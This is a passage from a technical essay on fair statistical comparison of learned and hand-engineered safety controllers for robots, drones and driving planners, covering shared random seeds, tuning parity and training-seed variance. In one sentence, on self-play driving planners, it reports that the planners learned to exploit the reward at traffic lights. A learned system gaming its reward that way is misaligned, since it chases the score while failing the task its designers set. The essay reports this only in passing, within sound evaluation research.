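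Buffalo and colleagues suggest testing with a placebo vaccine, which has no effect but uses extra random draws. The same test would work just as well for safety filters. A placebo filter would monitor the robot, draw whatever random numbers it needs and never intervene. If any run differs from the run with no filter, the draws are out of step. Matching runs suggest that the draws are in step but don't prove it, since the placebo may not trigger every branch of the program.

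### A trial with language-model agents

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, shared disturbances during training instead of testing. A language model with 2 billion parameters handled customer requests in a simulated back office by calling software tools, such as order lookup and refunds, that sometimes failed at random. The model attempted each request eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. An attempt can beat the average because it met fewer faults, so Sakib gave all eight attempts the same schedule of faults in one arm of the experiment and each attempt its own schedule in the other.

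The eight attempts call different tools in different orders, so the faults needed labels to match them across attempts. An early version labelled each fault by the call's position in the sequence, so an attempt that made one extra call got different faults from then on. The schedule then explained only 3% of the variance in scores. This share equals the correlation r between two attempts on the same schedule, so sharing a schedule was almost useless. Sakib relabelled each fault by the tool, the record it acted on and how many times that combination had occurred, and the share rose to between 33% and 38%. With a share in that range, one comparison between attempts on a shared schedule gives about as much information as one and a half comparisons on separate schedules. Sakib also corrected other defects, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the new labels.

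Sharing a grader's errors across attempts can make the difference between their scores less variable but the training signal more variable, as Sakib shows with an example. A model picks one of two actions with equal probability, and only one is right. The grader wrongly rejects one right answer in ten. Sharing its errors within a group of eight attempts reduces the variance of the difference between two scores from 0.495 to 0.450. But the training method weights each attempt's score, relative to the group average, by the change that would make that attempt more likely, then averages the results. The variance of that average more than doubles, from 0.002615 to 0.005845.

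A shared error rejects every right answer in the group at once, so the group contributes either its full update or nothing. Separate errors usually remove only one or two of the right answers, so the update changes less.

Unlike in the counterexample, sharing reduced the variance of the real model's updates. At eight saved stages of training, the reduction was 21% to 30% with grading errors and 40% to 63% with tool faults. It is less certain that the model learned better. Sakib had registered a criterion in advance that the success rate, averaged over the course of training, had to be at least 3 percentage points higher with sharing, and higher in each of three pairs of training runs. Neither condition met it. With tool faults the average gain was 3.7 points, but one pair showed a loss of 0.2 points. With grading errors the average gain was 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 3.3. By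 the end of training with tool faults, the model succeeded in 66.8% of test episodes with sharing and 61.8% without, but three pairs are too few to settle whether that gain is real.

But sharing faults also meant that the model learned nothing from just over half the groups, because all eight scores in each were identical. With separate faults, this happened in about 13% of groups.

The counterexample also applies to tests of controllers, because sharing helps with differences and not with everything else that an experimenter might compute from the same runs. The average violation rate over both controllers has a plus sign where the difference has a minus:

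(s₁² + s₀² + 2 r s₁ s₀) / 4n.

A positive correlation therefore makes this average less certain.

### Same draws, different runs

Correct labels give both controllers the same gusts and slips, but their runs can still diverge. Once one robot brakes and the other doesn't, they are in different places, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as the same gust. Labelling gusts by time alone means each one hits both robots at the same moment, wherever they are. Labelling them by time and place means a gust can blow down one alley and miss a robot that hasn't reached it, which is closer to real wind but usually gives a lower correlation between the controllers' results.

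Giving every controller the same disturbances is harder when other agents respond to the robot. A scripted pedestrian who walks the same path in every run gives each controller the same disturbance, but may walk into a robot that has been standing still for ten seconds. A pedestrian who reacts is more realistic, and the result should include those reactions, because a controller that startles people into the road should be penalized for it. The random draws can still fix what doesn't depend on the robot, such as the pedestrian's walking speed and when they look up, and the simulation's rules can determine the rest.

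If the robot's delay means that it meets a different person, the modeller must decide whether the two encounters share a random draw. Buffalo and colleagues discuss this choice for a clinic in which a patient sees one nurse in one version of events and a different nurse in the other. The modeller can attach the chance of infection to the appointment, so that both versions use the same draw, or to the pair of people, so that they use different draws. The first option assumes that the model already includes every relevant difference between the nurses. With the second, only averages over many appointments are comparable. The modeller can't leave this choice to software, because it is an assumption about the world.

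Even when every random draw is matched across runs, small differences between controllers can grow. A robot that arrives a tenth of a second later may meet a gap in the traffic or miss it. Klein and colleagues accept that, for similar reasons, a vaccine can truly increase disease in some runs, though less often than models with misaligned draws suggest. In a safety test, such accidents add to both the violations that a filter prevents and those it causes. Comparing a controller with a copy that acts a millisecond later is one way to estimate how common these accidents are. If the two often differ in whether a violation occurs, then many of the differences between two distinct controllers are accidents too.

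The computer can add randomness that no seed controls. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, causing small rounding differences that can grow over a long simulation or training run. Different hardware can have a larger effect. Sakib repeated one of the shared-schedule training runs with the same seed on another type of accelerator, and the success rate averaged over training rose from 85.2% to 90.2%. A single repetition can't show that the hardware was the cause, but the 5-point gap is far larger than the 0.3-point difference between the two designs in that condition. Running the same controller twice on the same seed shows whether a simulator repeats exactly. If it doesn't, pairing is still valid but less effective.

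### Would the other controller have avoided this crash?

Suppose controller A crashes in one run of a shared test and controller B does not. The two controllers' violation rates are not enough to support the claim that B would have avoided A's crash, because that claim is about a single run.

Suppose at some point the simulator decides by chance whether a crash occurs, with probability 0.3 under A and 0.2 under B. It draws one number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and uses it for both. A crashes if U is below 0.3. The programmer can choose which values of U make B crash. If B crashes when U is below 0.2, every crash of B is also a crash of A. If B crashes when U is 0.8 or more, the two never crash in the same run. B's crash probability is 0.2 in both versions. The table adds a third version, in which B has its own separate draw.

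| How B uses chance | Both crash | Only A crashes | Only B crashes | Share of A's crashes that B avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low values of A's draw | 20% | 10% | 0% | One third |
| High values of A's draw | 0% | 30% | 20% | All |
| A separate draw | 6% | 24% | 14% | Four fifths |

The crash rates are the same in every row, so no number of runs could show which row is right, and neither could real-machine data that included only crash rates. One line of code determines whether B avoids a third of A's crashes or all of them. The correlation between the outcomes also changes, from 0.76 in the first row to −0.33 in the second.

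The same problem affects the count of violations prevented and caused. If A is the robot without a filter and B is the robot with one, then in the first row the filter prevents a crash in 10% of runs and causes none. In the second row, it prevents a crash in 30% of runs and causes a crash in 20%. The risk ratio is two thirds in both rows.

Sharing disturbances also affects scores based on which controller did better in each scenario. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compared language models whose random choices came either from a shared source or from separate ones. For average benchmark scores, sharing led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. In head-to-head comparisons of answers, sharing changed the models' win rates, and with more than two models it can also change their ranking, even with unlimited samples. A difference in average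 violation rates does not depend on how the controllers shared their randomness, but a win rate can, so a report that one controller "won" 60% of scenarios needs to explain how they shared it.

With more than two outcomes, the choice of coding can give stranger results. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) gives an example with four possible outcomes. A change of action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Yet under one ordering of the outcomes along the random draw, a run that ended in outcome 2 would have ended in outcome 3 after the change. The paper proposes a condition that rules out such reversals and a way of generating the noise that satisfies it. The condition is sensible, but it is an added assumption, and knowing the outcome probabilities is not enough to test it.

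Buffalo and colleagues use the first row's coding for their vaccine, so a better vaccine can prevent an infection but never cause one. This is easy to defend for a vaccine, but a safety filter can also cause crashes, and the same coding could hide them.

Claims about single runs are better supported when the random draw represents a physical quantity that both controllers would have faced. For example, the balancing board's flywheel turns the board only if the pulse overcomes the tyre's grip. If the simulator draws the grip as a force, a full-strength pulse turns the board whenever a weaker one would have, and the simulated physics determines what would have happened with the other controller. If the simulator draws only whether the board turns, with a higher probability for a stronger pulse, the answer depends on how the programmer assigned the draws.

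## Equal tuning, data and information

Shared seeds expose every controller to the same random conditions, but they don't equalize how much each one was trained or tuned beforehand. A team might train a network for 200 million simulated steps on the test task, then compare it with a control law that still has its factory settings. If both fly through identical gusts, the paired difference will be precise, but it will mix the effect of the design with the effect of training and tuning.

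Let p*_L be the lowest violation probability that any controller of the learned controller's type could reach with ideal tuning. The learned controller's tuning shortfall is then t_L = p_L − p*_L. With the same quantities for the hand-engineered controller,

p_L − p_H = (p*_L − p*_H) + t_L − t_H.

The experiment estimates the left-hand side. The bracket is the difference between the two types of controller, and running more shared scenarios cannot separate it from the shortfalls. Suppose the learned controller violates safety in 4% of scenarios and the hand-engineered one in 7%. If better gains would have lowered the hand-engineered controller's rate to 3%, the learned one did better only because nobody had looked for those gains.

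### Four parts of parity

Two controllers are equally prepared if they were tuned for the same objective, with the same scenarios available and the same budget of effort and computing, and if they receive the same information while running.

In a simulator, it is easy to give learned and hand-engineered controllers the same objective. Classical control design often minimises a cost function, such as squared error plus squared effort. Yuan and colleagues set the reward in their benchmark to the negative of that cost, so a network and a linear quadratic regulator can be optimised for the same objective. Their simulator also makes the equations of motion available to every controller, so a learned controller can start with the same physical model as a hand-engineered one.

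The scenarios used for tuning affect both kinds of controller. Gains that an engineer set during gentle manoeuvres may do badly in violent ones, just as a network may do badly on a task it wasn't trained on.

A rule-based controller can have an advantage if it receives more information at run time. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) compared a learned driving planner with PDM-Lite, a rule-based one, in the simulator CARLA. A planner chooses the path and speed that a lower-level controller then follows. PDM-Lite scored 73 out of 100 and the learned planner scored 64. But PDM-Lite reads the type and parameters of each staged hazard from the test software and has special rules for some of them. No existing perception system could supply that information on a road, so the nine-point lead is weak evidence that rule-based planners are better in general.

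The tuning budget matters because trying more settings helps by itself. If an engineer tries k settings at random and keeps the best, that setting beats, on average, a share k/(k + 1) of all the settings available. The share is one half for a single try and about 95% for 20. A team that trains 20 versions of its network but tests the baseline with one set of gains has given the network an advantage. It is fairer to tune each controller until more tuning no longer helps, and to report how much tuning that took, than to give both the same number of simulated steps. A control law with eight gains stops improving long before a network with hundreds of thousands of weights does.

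### A repaired baseline for quadrotors

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, applied most of this to small four-rotor drones. The drone starts away from its target and has to follow a moving point. Their learned controller is a network trained by proximal policy optimisation. The hand-engineered one is a *geometric controller*, which calculates the acceleration needed to reduce the position error, then the tilt needed to produce that acceleration, then the torque needed to produce that tilt. Its designer has to choose eight gains.

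The team found three asymmetries in earlier comparisons, all favouring learning. Researchers had optimised the network for the task's objective but set the geometric controller's gains by hand. They had trained the network on moving paths but tuned the gains while the drone hovered. They had also given the network the path ahead but left out the terms that let a geometric controller use the same information. They did this for ordinary reasons, as tuning near hover is simple and rarely breaks a drone, and some researchers just used the controller in a commercial drone's firmware.

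The studies surveyed for this finding were less one-sided than it suggests. Four of them ran both kinds of controller, and in all four only the learned controller was optimised for the objective. The other two asymmetries, in training on moving paths and in access to the path ahead, appear in only one of the four. In the other three, neither controller had such training or access.

Kunapuli and colleagues repaired the baseline by tuning its gains with Optuna, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. They tuned the gains to maximise the same reward the network was trained on, using the same looping curves, and gave both controllers the next ten points of the path. Each controller then flew 1,000 simulated runs per task, with the same goals as the others. The team didn't equalise the tuning budget, but with so few gains they probably didn't need to.

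The effect of each repair was measured on a second vehicle, a quadrotor with a rigid arm whose tip has to follow the path. Out of a maximum reward of 15, the fully repaired geometric controller scored 13.79 and the learned one 13.62. With hand-set gains the geometric controller scored 13.49, so this one fault reversed the ranking. The learned controller's apparent lead of 0.13 is the baseline's shortfall of 0.30 minus the learned controller's true deficit of 0.17. Tuning on hovering instead of curves lowered the geometric controller's score by only 0.1. Hiding the path ahead lowered its score by nearly 2 points, and the learned controller's by about as much.

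The next table compares the best version of each controller on both vehicles.

| Vehicle | Controller | Reward | Position error (m) | Heading error (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Learned | 14.20 | 0.119 | 0.274 |
| Quadrotor | Geometric | 13.45 | 0.158 | 0.483 |
| Quadrotor with arm | Learned | 13.62 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| Quadrotor with arm | Geometric | 13.79 | 0.136 | 0.405 |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller does better on the reward and that the learned one has only a slight advantage in position error. That is true of the vehicle with an arm, but on the plain quadrotor the learned controller does better on all three measures. One would expect the opposite, because the geometric controller steers the drone's centre of mass and the team had thought it would do worse when the target was the tip of an arm.

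The way the error changes over time explains some of the mixed results. The learned controller removes the initial error faster but keeps a small offset, while the geometric controller's error shrinks to zero, so a longer run would favour the geometric controller. The team did not rerun the earlier studies' experiments, so its results show that unequal preparation can distort a comparison, but not how much of any published gap is due to unequal preparation.

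None of these numbers measures safety, because the experiment had no obstacles and no set of unsafe states. The averages also don't show how bad some runs were. On the plain quadrotor, the geometric controller's position error averaged 0.16 metres. Its standard deviation was 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the learned controller. An error can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that some runs had errors far above the mean. Near a wall, safety would depend on those runs.

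The learned controller was clearly better in a ball-catching test, in which the drone with an arm had to get under a thrown ball. One of the two learned controllers, like the geometric controller, received only the state of the centre of mass.

| Time available (seconds) | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with the state of the arm's tip | 65% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Learned, with the state of the centre of mass | 72% | 75% | 85% | 94% |
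| Geometric | 30% | 37% | 49% | 97% |

The learned controller caught more than twice as many of the fastest balls as the geometric one when both had the same information, so a difference in information doesn't explain the gap. The team suspects the cause is the geometric controller's nested structure, in which the drone must tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The learned controller that was given the arm's state came second on the fastest balls, although the paper describes it as the best at every speed.

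### Training on the test's own disturbances

Giving controllers equal access to tuning scenarios does not settle whether any of them should train on the test's disturbance distribution. Kunapuli and colleagues ran two experiments relevant to this question.

In the first test, the team varied the plain quadrotor's mass, inertia and thrust at random within a 20% range. Some controllers had trained on a drone with fixed properties, others on the same 20% range and others on a 40% range. Compared with training on fixed properties, training on the 20% range raised the learned controller's reward from 13.35 to 13.56 and the geometric controller's from 12.01 to 12.16. The team concludes that learning makes better use of randomised training. But the two gains are nearly equal. The learned controller already coped better with an unfamiliar drone, scoring 1.3 points higher without randomisation, and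 randomisation added little.

In the second experiment, the test drone had realistic motors, which take time to change speed and have a maximum thrust.

| Motors during training or tuning | Learned | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised, with instant response | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| The same as in the test | 13.1 | 12.6 |

The learned controller that trained with idealised motors was close to useless. According to the team, it had probably learned to jump between extreme commands, which real motors can't follow. The change hardly affected the geometric controller. A study that reported only the bottom row would show a modest advantage for learning, but not how much that advantage depends on knowing the motors.

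Training with the right motor lag is still legitimate, because an engineer can measure the lag on a bench before the drone flies, and a designer of control laws would use the measurement too. Training on the test's distribution is fair if the distribution describes something the designer could know before deployment, every controller has access to it, and the claim covers only those conditions.

Training on the test scenarios themselves gives a controller the answers, as happened with the fjord's gate controllers. Held-out evaluation seeds prevent this, but they don't help if the distribution contains a regularity that exists only in the simulator. Suppose every simulated gust lasts exactly two seconds. A network can learn to lean into the wind and straighten up after two seconds, and it will do this well on fresh gusts from the same generator. A hand-written law that reacts to the current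 wind will score worse on this test but may be safer outdoors, where gusts vary in length. Disturbance ranges that the experimenter guessed carry the same risk. Testing every controller under at least one set of conditions that none of them trained on, as in the top row of the motor table, exposes this kind of dependence.

### When simple rules beat learned planners

nuPlan is a driving simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds and earns a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, speed and time to collision. An at-fault collision or a departure from the road usually reduces the score to zero. The other cars either replay their recorded paths or react to the car under test.

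Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested planners on 1,118 of these scenarios. One was the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following rule from 2000 that sets the acceleration to

a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where v is the speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap that the driver wants. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes as the gap closes. This rule scored 76 in replayed traffic and 77 in reactive traffic, while the best learned planner scored 73 and 72. The choice of constants mattered a great deal. When the team lowered the acceleration limit a from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared, the rule's reactive score dropped to 54. With that setting as the baseline, the learned planner would have won by 18 points instead of losing by 5.

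The team's own planner, PDM-Closed, runs this rule at five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates the 15 resulting paths, scores them and drives the best one. PDM-Closed scored 93 in replayed traffic and 92 in reactive traffic, about 20 points above the best learned planner.

This time the preparation favoured the rule-based planner. PDM-Closed picks its path with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's, and it predicts the car's motion with the simulator's vehicle model. In reactive traffic, the surrounding cars use the car-following rule that PDM-Closed is built on. The learned planners had trained to predict where a human driver would go, which turned out to be a different skill from driving. The network that predicted human paths best scored only 50 and 54 when it had to drive. *MDG* (2025), a later study, marks PDM-Closed with a star in its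 results to show that the planner has built-in knowledge of the scoring.

The plain rule has no such scoring function, and the other cars in replayed traffic don't follow it. It still outscored every learned planner in that traffic, though only by three points. So the 2023 result shows that simple rules were a stronger baseline than researchers had assumed, but the 20-point margin is partly due to unequal preparation.

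Learned planners have since closed most of the gap. Jaeger and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning on 500 million simulated steps, rewarding progress along the route and ending the run immediately after a collision. They designed this reward so that the policy that maximized it would also score best on the benchmark. The table gives their results and those of two planners from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026), all on the same 1,118 scenarios.

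| Planner | How it works | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Learned by imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | Learned by reinforcement | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Gigaflow | Learned by reinforcement against copies of itself | not reported | 93.8 |
| Mosaic | Chooses between rules and a learned planner | 95.6 | 94.2 |

CaRL comes within 1.5 points of PDM-Closed, but it falls short of a perfect collision score by over a third more than PDM-Closed does. On the benchmark's collision score, where 100 means no at-fault collisions, CaRL is 2.6 points short in replayed traffic and 2.9 in reactive traffic, compared with 1.9 and 2.1 for PDM-Closed.

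Gigaflow is the only purely learned planner in the comparison by Le Large and colleagues that beats PDM-Closed, and it wasn't trained on any nuPlan data. It is closed-source, which makes the result hard to check. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained planners in a similar way, but these fell short of Gigaflow on two other benchmarks, partly because they had learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights. The team also used a different type of network and a different map, so the shortfall is a reason for caution about Gigaflow's result but doesn't count as a failed replication.

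The ranking also depends on what controls the other cars. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-driven traffic with cars controlled by a learned model. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3 and Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7, which reversed their order. On a random set, PDM-Closed stayed ahead, at 90.6 against 88.5. The new traffic resembles recorded driving more closely than the old, at least in how near cars come to colliding. But it comes from a diffusion model, the same kind of network as Diffusion Planner, so it may favour that planner much as the old traffic favoured PDM-Closed. This can't be the whole explanation, because PlanTF, a different kind of imitation planner, gained 13 points on the hard set.

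PDM-Closed also has limits that the standard scenarios seldom test, such as never changing lanes. *RAD-LAD* (2026) argues that benchmarks of rare situations partly reflect such design limits. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive, a purely learned planner, were both unreliable on one of these benchmarks, a set of 80 scenarios that includes crashed cars and jaywalkers. Le Large and colleagues report scores of 41 for PDM-Closed and 37 for FlowDrive.

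### Methods and systems

Some practitioners would object to repairing the baseline. A drone operator who buys a learned controller will use it in place of the existing one as currently tuned. Kunapuli and colleagues retuned the geometric controller for each task, but they report that earlier comparisons used one set of gains per drone, which is closer to how people fly. Gains optimised in a simulator may also be less safe than they look, because an engineer's cautious settings can allow for sensor noise or a flexing frame that the simulator leaves out. And if a type of controller is so hard to tune that most engineers tune it badly, that is a real drawback of the controller.

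These are good reasons to test the existing controller as it is, provided that the claim is about two configured systems, such as "this network violates safety less often than the controller now on this drone." Retuning would then be a mistake, because it would replace one of the systems being compared. The two may even use different sensors, if they would do so in service. But both should be in the form people would use, and nobody should adjust either after seeing the test results.

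The claim "learned controllers are safer than geometric ones at this task" is about methods, so it concerns the bracketed term in the formula, p*_L − p*_H. Supporting it requires both tuning shortfalls to be small, which requires all four parts of parity. A comparison with factory settings can't support it, however many scenarios the controllers share, but papers often draw this kind of conclusion from such comparisons.

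The method claim also matters to the operator. If an automatic tuner can remove most of the existing controller's violations, retuning may be cheaper than replacing the controller, and easier to certify. A comparison for a buyer should therefore include the existing controller both as deployed and after automatic tuning.

Le Large and colleagues ran both kinds of test on nuPlan, comparing PDM-Closed with an extended version of FlowDrive, a learned planner with some rules added to choose its final path. Each planner's own emergency brake acts only below 5 metres per second and brakes fairly gently. With these brakes, each planner had 25 at-fault collisions in the 1,118 scenarios. The team then gave both the same stricter brake, which works at any speed and brakes about twice as hard. PDM-Closed then had 17 collisions and the learned planner 15, a difference the team attributes to chance. When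 the team used software to choose between the two planners at each moment, there were 16 collisions with the stricter brake and 40 with no emergency brake. In these scenarios, the number of collisions depended far more on the brake than on whether the planner was learned.

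## Training seeds and evaluation seeds

Even with equal tuning, a learned controller's performance depends partly on chance. The *training seed* fixes the network's starting weights and the random choices in training, so running the same program with a new training seed produces a different controller. The *evaluation seed* fixes the wind, friction and starting position in a test scenario, so a new evaluation seed tests the same controller under different conditions.

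*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports both kinds of variation for a low-cost robot arm that learned a task from demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, the controller from one training seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while the controller from another succeeded in none, and in none again when re-tested. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed's controller scored 3 and the second's scored 7. Six days later, the controller that had scored 7 scored 2.

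### One controller or the method that produces it

An experimenter can ask whether a particular trained controller is safer than the hand-engineered one, or whether the training method reliably produces safer controllers. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare a trained agent to one rat in a maze and the learning algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Timing one rat many times gives a good estimate of that rat's speed but a poor estimate of its subspecies' speed.

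A manufacturer that trains one network, tests it and copies it into every drone needs to know how well that network works, but if it plans to retrain for each new drone model, it needs to know how well the training method works. Research papers usually make claims about training methods, because other people will train their own controllers.

To answer both questions with one experiment, the experimenter can train K controllers with different seeds and run each of them, along with the hand-engineered controller, on the same N scenarios. Statisticians call this a *crossed design*, because every controller meets every scenario. Let D_ks be the paired difference in violations between trained controller k and the hand-engineered controller in scenario s. It has four parts:

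D_ks = μ + a_k + b_s + c_ks.

Here μ is the method's true average difference, a_k is how far controller k lies from that average, and b_s is how far scenario s favours one side whatever the training seed. The interaction c_ks is what remains, such as one trained controller's particular trouble with gusts from the left. If these effects are independent and have standard deviations T, S and I, the average of all KN differences has variance

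T²/K + S²/N + I²/(KN).

The term a_k is the same in all N of controller k's results, so only training more controllers can average it out. Likewise, b_s is the same for all K controllers, so only running more scenarios reduces its influence.

Suppose T is 4 percentage points, S is 30 and I is 20. The table gives each term's contribution to the variance, in squared percentage points, and the standard error in percentage points.

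| Trained controllers (K) | Scenarios (N) | Training | Scenario | Interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 5.33 | 1.80 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 5.33 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 500 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.60 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.3 |

With three trained controllers and 500 scenarios, the standard error is 2.7 points. Using 100 times as many scenarios lowers it only to 2.3, while training seven more controllers and keeping the original 500 scenarios lowers it to 1.9.

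If a claim is about one particular trained controller, a_k is part of the quantity being estimated, not an error. The variance is then (S² + I²)/N, so the standard error is 1.6 points with 500 scenarios and 0.16 with 50,000. The manufacturer with a single network can therefore get a precise estimate just by running more scenarios.

A training effect of 4 points is realistic. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 points between training seeds in the success rates of simulated robots. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) found standard deviations of 1.15 and 5.55 points for two learned controllers of a legged robot, with three seeds each.

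Sometimes the number of scenarios limits the precision instead. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of network to find a red ball on a small grid, with 30 training seeds for each kind and 64 test maps. For the simpler network, the standard deviation of the success rate was about 6 points between seeds and 30 between maps. With only 64 maps, the variation between maps alone gives an interval of about 7 points either side of the network's success rate on new maps, and adding training runs could not narrow that to 5.

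### Why 1,500 runs are not 1,500 tests of the method

Running three trained controllers on 500 scenarios gives 1,500 episodes. An experimenter who treats these as independent tests of the training method divides the total variance, 4² + 30² + 20² = 1,316, by 1,500 and gets a standard error of 0.94 points. The correct standard error is 2.7 points, so a measured advantage of 3 points is only slightly more than one standard error, not more than three. For evaluating the method, the 1,500 episodes are as informative as about 178 independent ones, each with a newly trained controller and a new scenario.

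This mistake is a form of false replication, and it isn't limited to robots. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, warns that 200 evaluation questions do not provide 200 independent training seeds. Several saved checkpoints from one training run also don't count as separate runs.

The experimenter could give each trained controller its own 500 scenarios and run the hand-engineered controller on all 1,500. In the example, this lowers the standard error slightly, to 2.5 points, because the test covers more scenarios. But it makes the trained controllers harder to compare with one another, since one may have had easier scenarios.

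*Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of language models that train on their own answers, ran into this problem. In one training run of a method based on majority votes, the model learned to solve more problems than it forgot how to solve, while in two other runs it lost more than it gained. The first run had been scored on a full set of problems and the others on only 175 of them, so the difference could have come from the test. But on the same 175 problems, the first run still gained 20 and lost 11, so the test set was not the cause. Sharma's tax simulation uses a single seed for training and testing, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two.

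### How many training runs

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed, then divided the runs into two groups of five. A statistical test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds differed. This shows that such a false result can occur, but not how often. A valid test would give a result that extreme in only about one random split in 600, so either the split was unusual or the test overstated the evidence.

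Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how to use power analysis to choose the number of seeds. Power analysis calculates how many runs a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that three to ten runs were still the norm. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games and concluded that reliable median scores needed about 50 to 100 runs, more than was feasible for most research projects.

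For two methods whose results have the same standard deviation σ between seeds, the usual calculation gives

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

training runs per method, where Δ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement, applies it with a standard deviation of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. When the rival is a single hand-engineered controller, only one side varies with the training seed and the factor of 2 disappears, so about half as many training runs are enough, provided there are enough scenarios.

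The formula requires the true σ, but a few runs give a poor estimate of it. If three trained controllers have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for their method's average extends about 10 points either side of the estimate, even with unlimited scenarios. With ten controllers and the same standard deviation, the interval extends about 3 points either side.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured this for reinforcement learning with safety constraints in *CRAX*. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated tasks, then calculated how wide the intervals would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the 95% interval extended above and below the mean score by about 90% of that score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have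 similar scores and the next 17 varied more.

The team used ten seeds for its main results and thinks that going beyond five helps little on most tasks. Five may be enough to rank methods that are far apart, but the case is less convincing for checking a safety limit. Under the benchmark, a controller is safe if its average cost per episode, a penalty for entering hazards and similar breaches, stays below 25. If the average is 22 and the interval extends 22% either side, the interval runs from about 17 to 27, so five seeds would not settle whether the controller meets the limit.

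Even ten training runs can fail to include a rare bad one. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of training runs of DQN, a standard learning algorithm, did very badly on a simple navigation task. The probability that ten runs include none of these is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An experimenter who missed them would overestimate the method's average performance and underestimate how much it varies. Around 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately on that task.

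Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising runs with the *interquartile mean*, which discards the top and bottom quarters of scores and averages the rest. It gives stable comparisons over many games with few runs. But Patterson and colleagues point out that it can discard catastrophic failures, which are the most important results in a safety test. A safety study should report the worst run and the spread along with the mean.

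Studies from 2026 still vary in how many runs they use, but some now check their own earlier claims. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdraws a finding from its previous draft, in which one training run had scored 0 out of 14. Across five seeds, the same training procedure scored anywhere from 0.00 to 0.86. *Phantom Gains* uses only three seeds and reports the range of results instead of a combined significance test. Reveron-Fonseca recommends running a short pilot to estimate each source of variation, then deciding whether to add training runs, scenarios or repeats.

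The best choice also depends on the measure. For the two networks on the grid, detecting a 10-point gap took about 11 training seeds when the measure was final success, but 93 when it was the share of runs that "acquired" the task, a yes-or-no label. Replaying saved versions of the stronger network with new random numbers changed that label for 8 of its 30 training runs. A study that uses a threshold to label each trained controller "safe" or "unsafe" may have the same problem, which it can avoid by reporting violation rates instead.

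Using the same training seeds for two learning methods does not always help. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats runs of different algorithms as unpaired. Reveron-Fonseca gave both kinds of network the same 30 seeds, but the difference between them varied from seed to seed by about 12 points, as much as it would have with unrelated seeds. Sharing seeds helped in Sharma's simulation, where both arms used the same algorithm.

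### A designer has no seed

A hand-engineered controller is the same program every time, so it adds nothing to the training term. This makes a claim about that particular controller easier to test, but does not make the controller representative of hand engineering. Another engineer with the same specification might choose a different braking rule or a wider margin, which could make the controller much safer or much less safe.

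A study with 30 trained networks and one hand-engineered control law has 30 samples of the training method but only one of the design process. It can estimate how much results vary when the team retrains its network, but not how much they would vary if someone else redesigned the control law. The standard error therefore includes only the variation from retraining.

A team could have several engineers each design a controller from the same specification, but this would be expensive. If software tunes the gains, as in the quadrotor comparison by Kunapuli and colleagues, the team can easily repeat the tuning with different random seeds. The repeated runs show how much the gains vary, but they all use the same control law. Most studies will have only one hand-engineered controller, so their conclusions should name that controller instead of referring to hand-engineered controllers in general.

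Engineers have probably discarded or repaired worse versions of an established controller over the years. Comparing it with an average training run therefore favours the hand-engineered baseline, because only the baseline has been through this selection.

### Picking the best run

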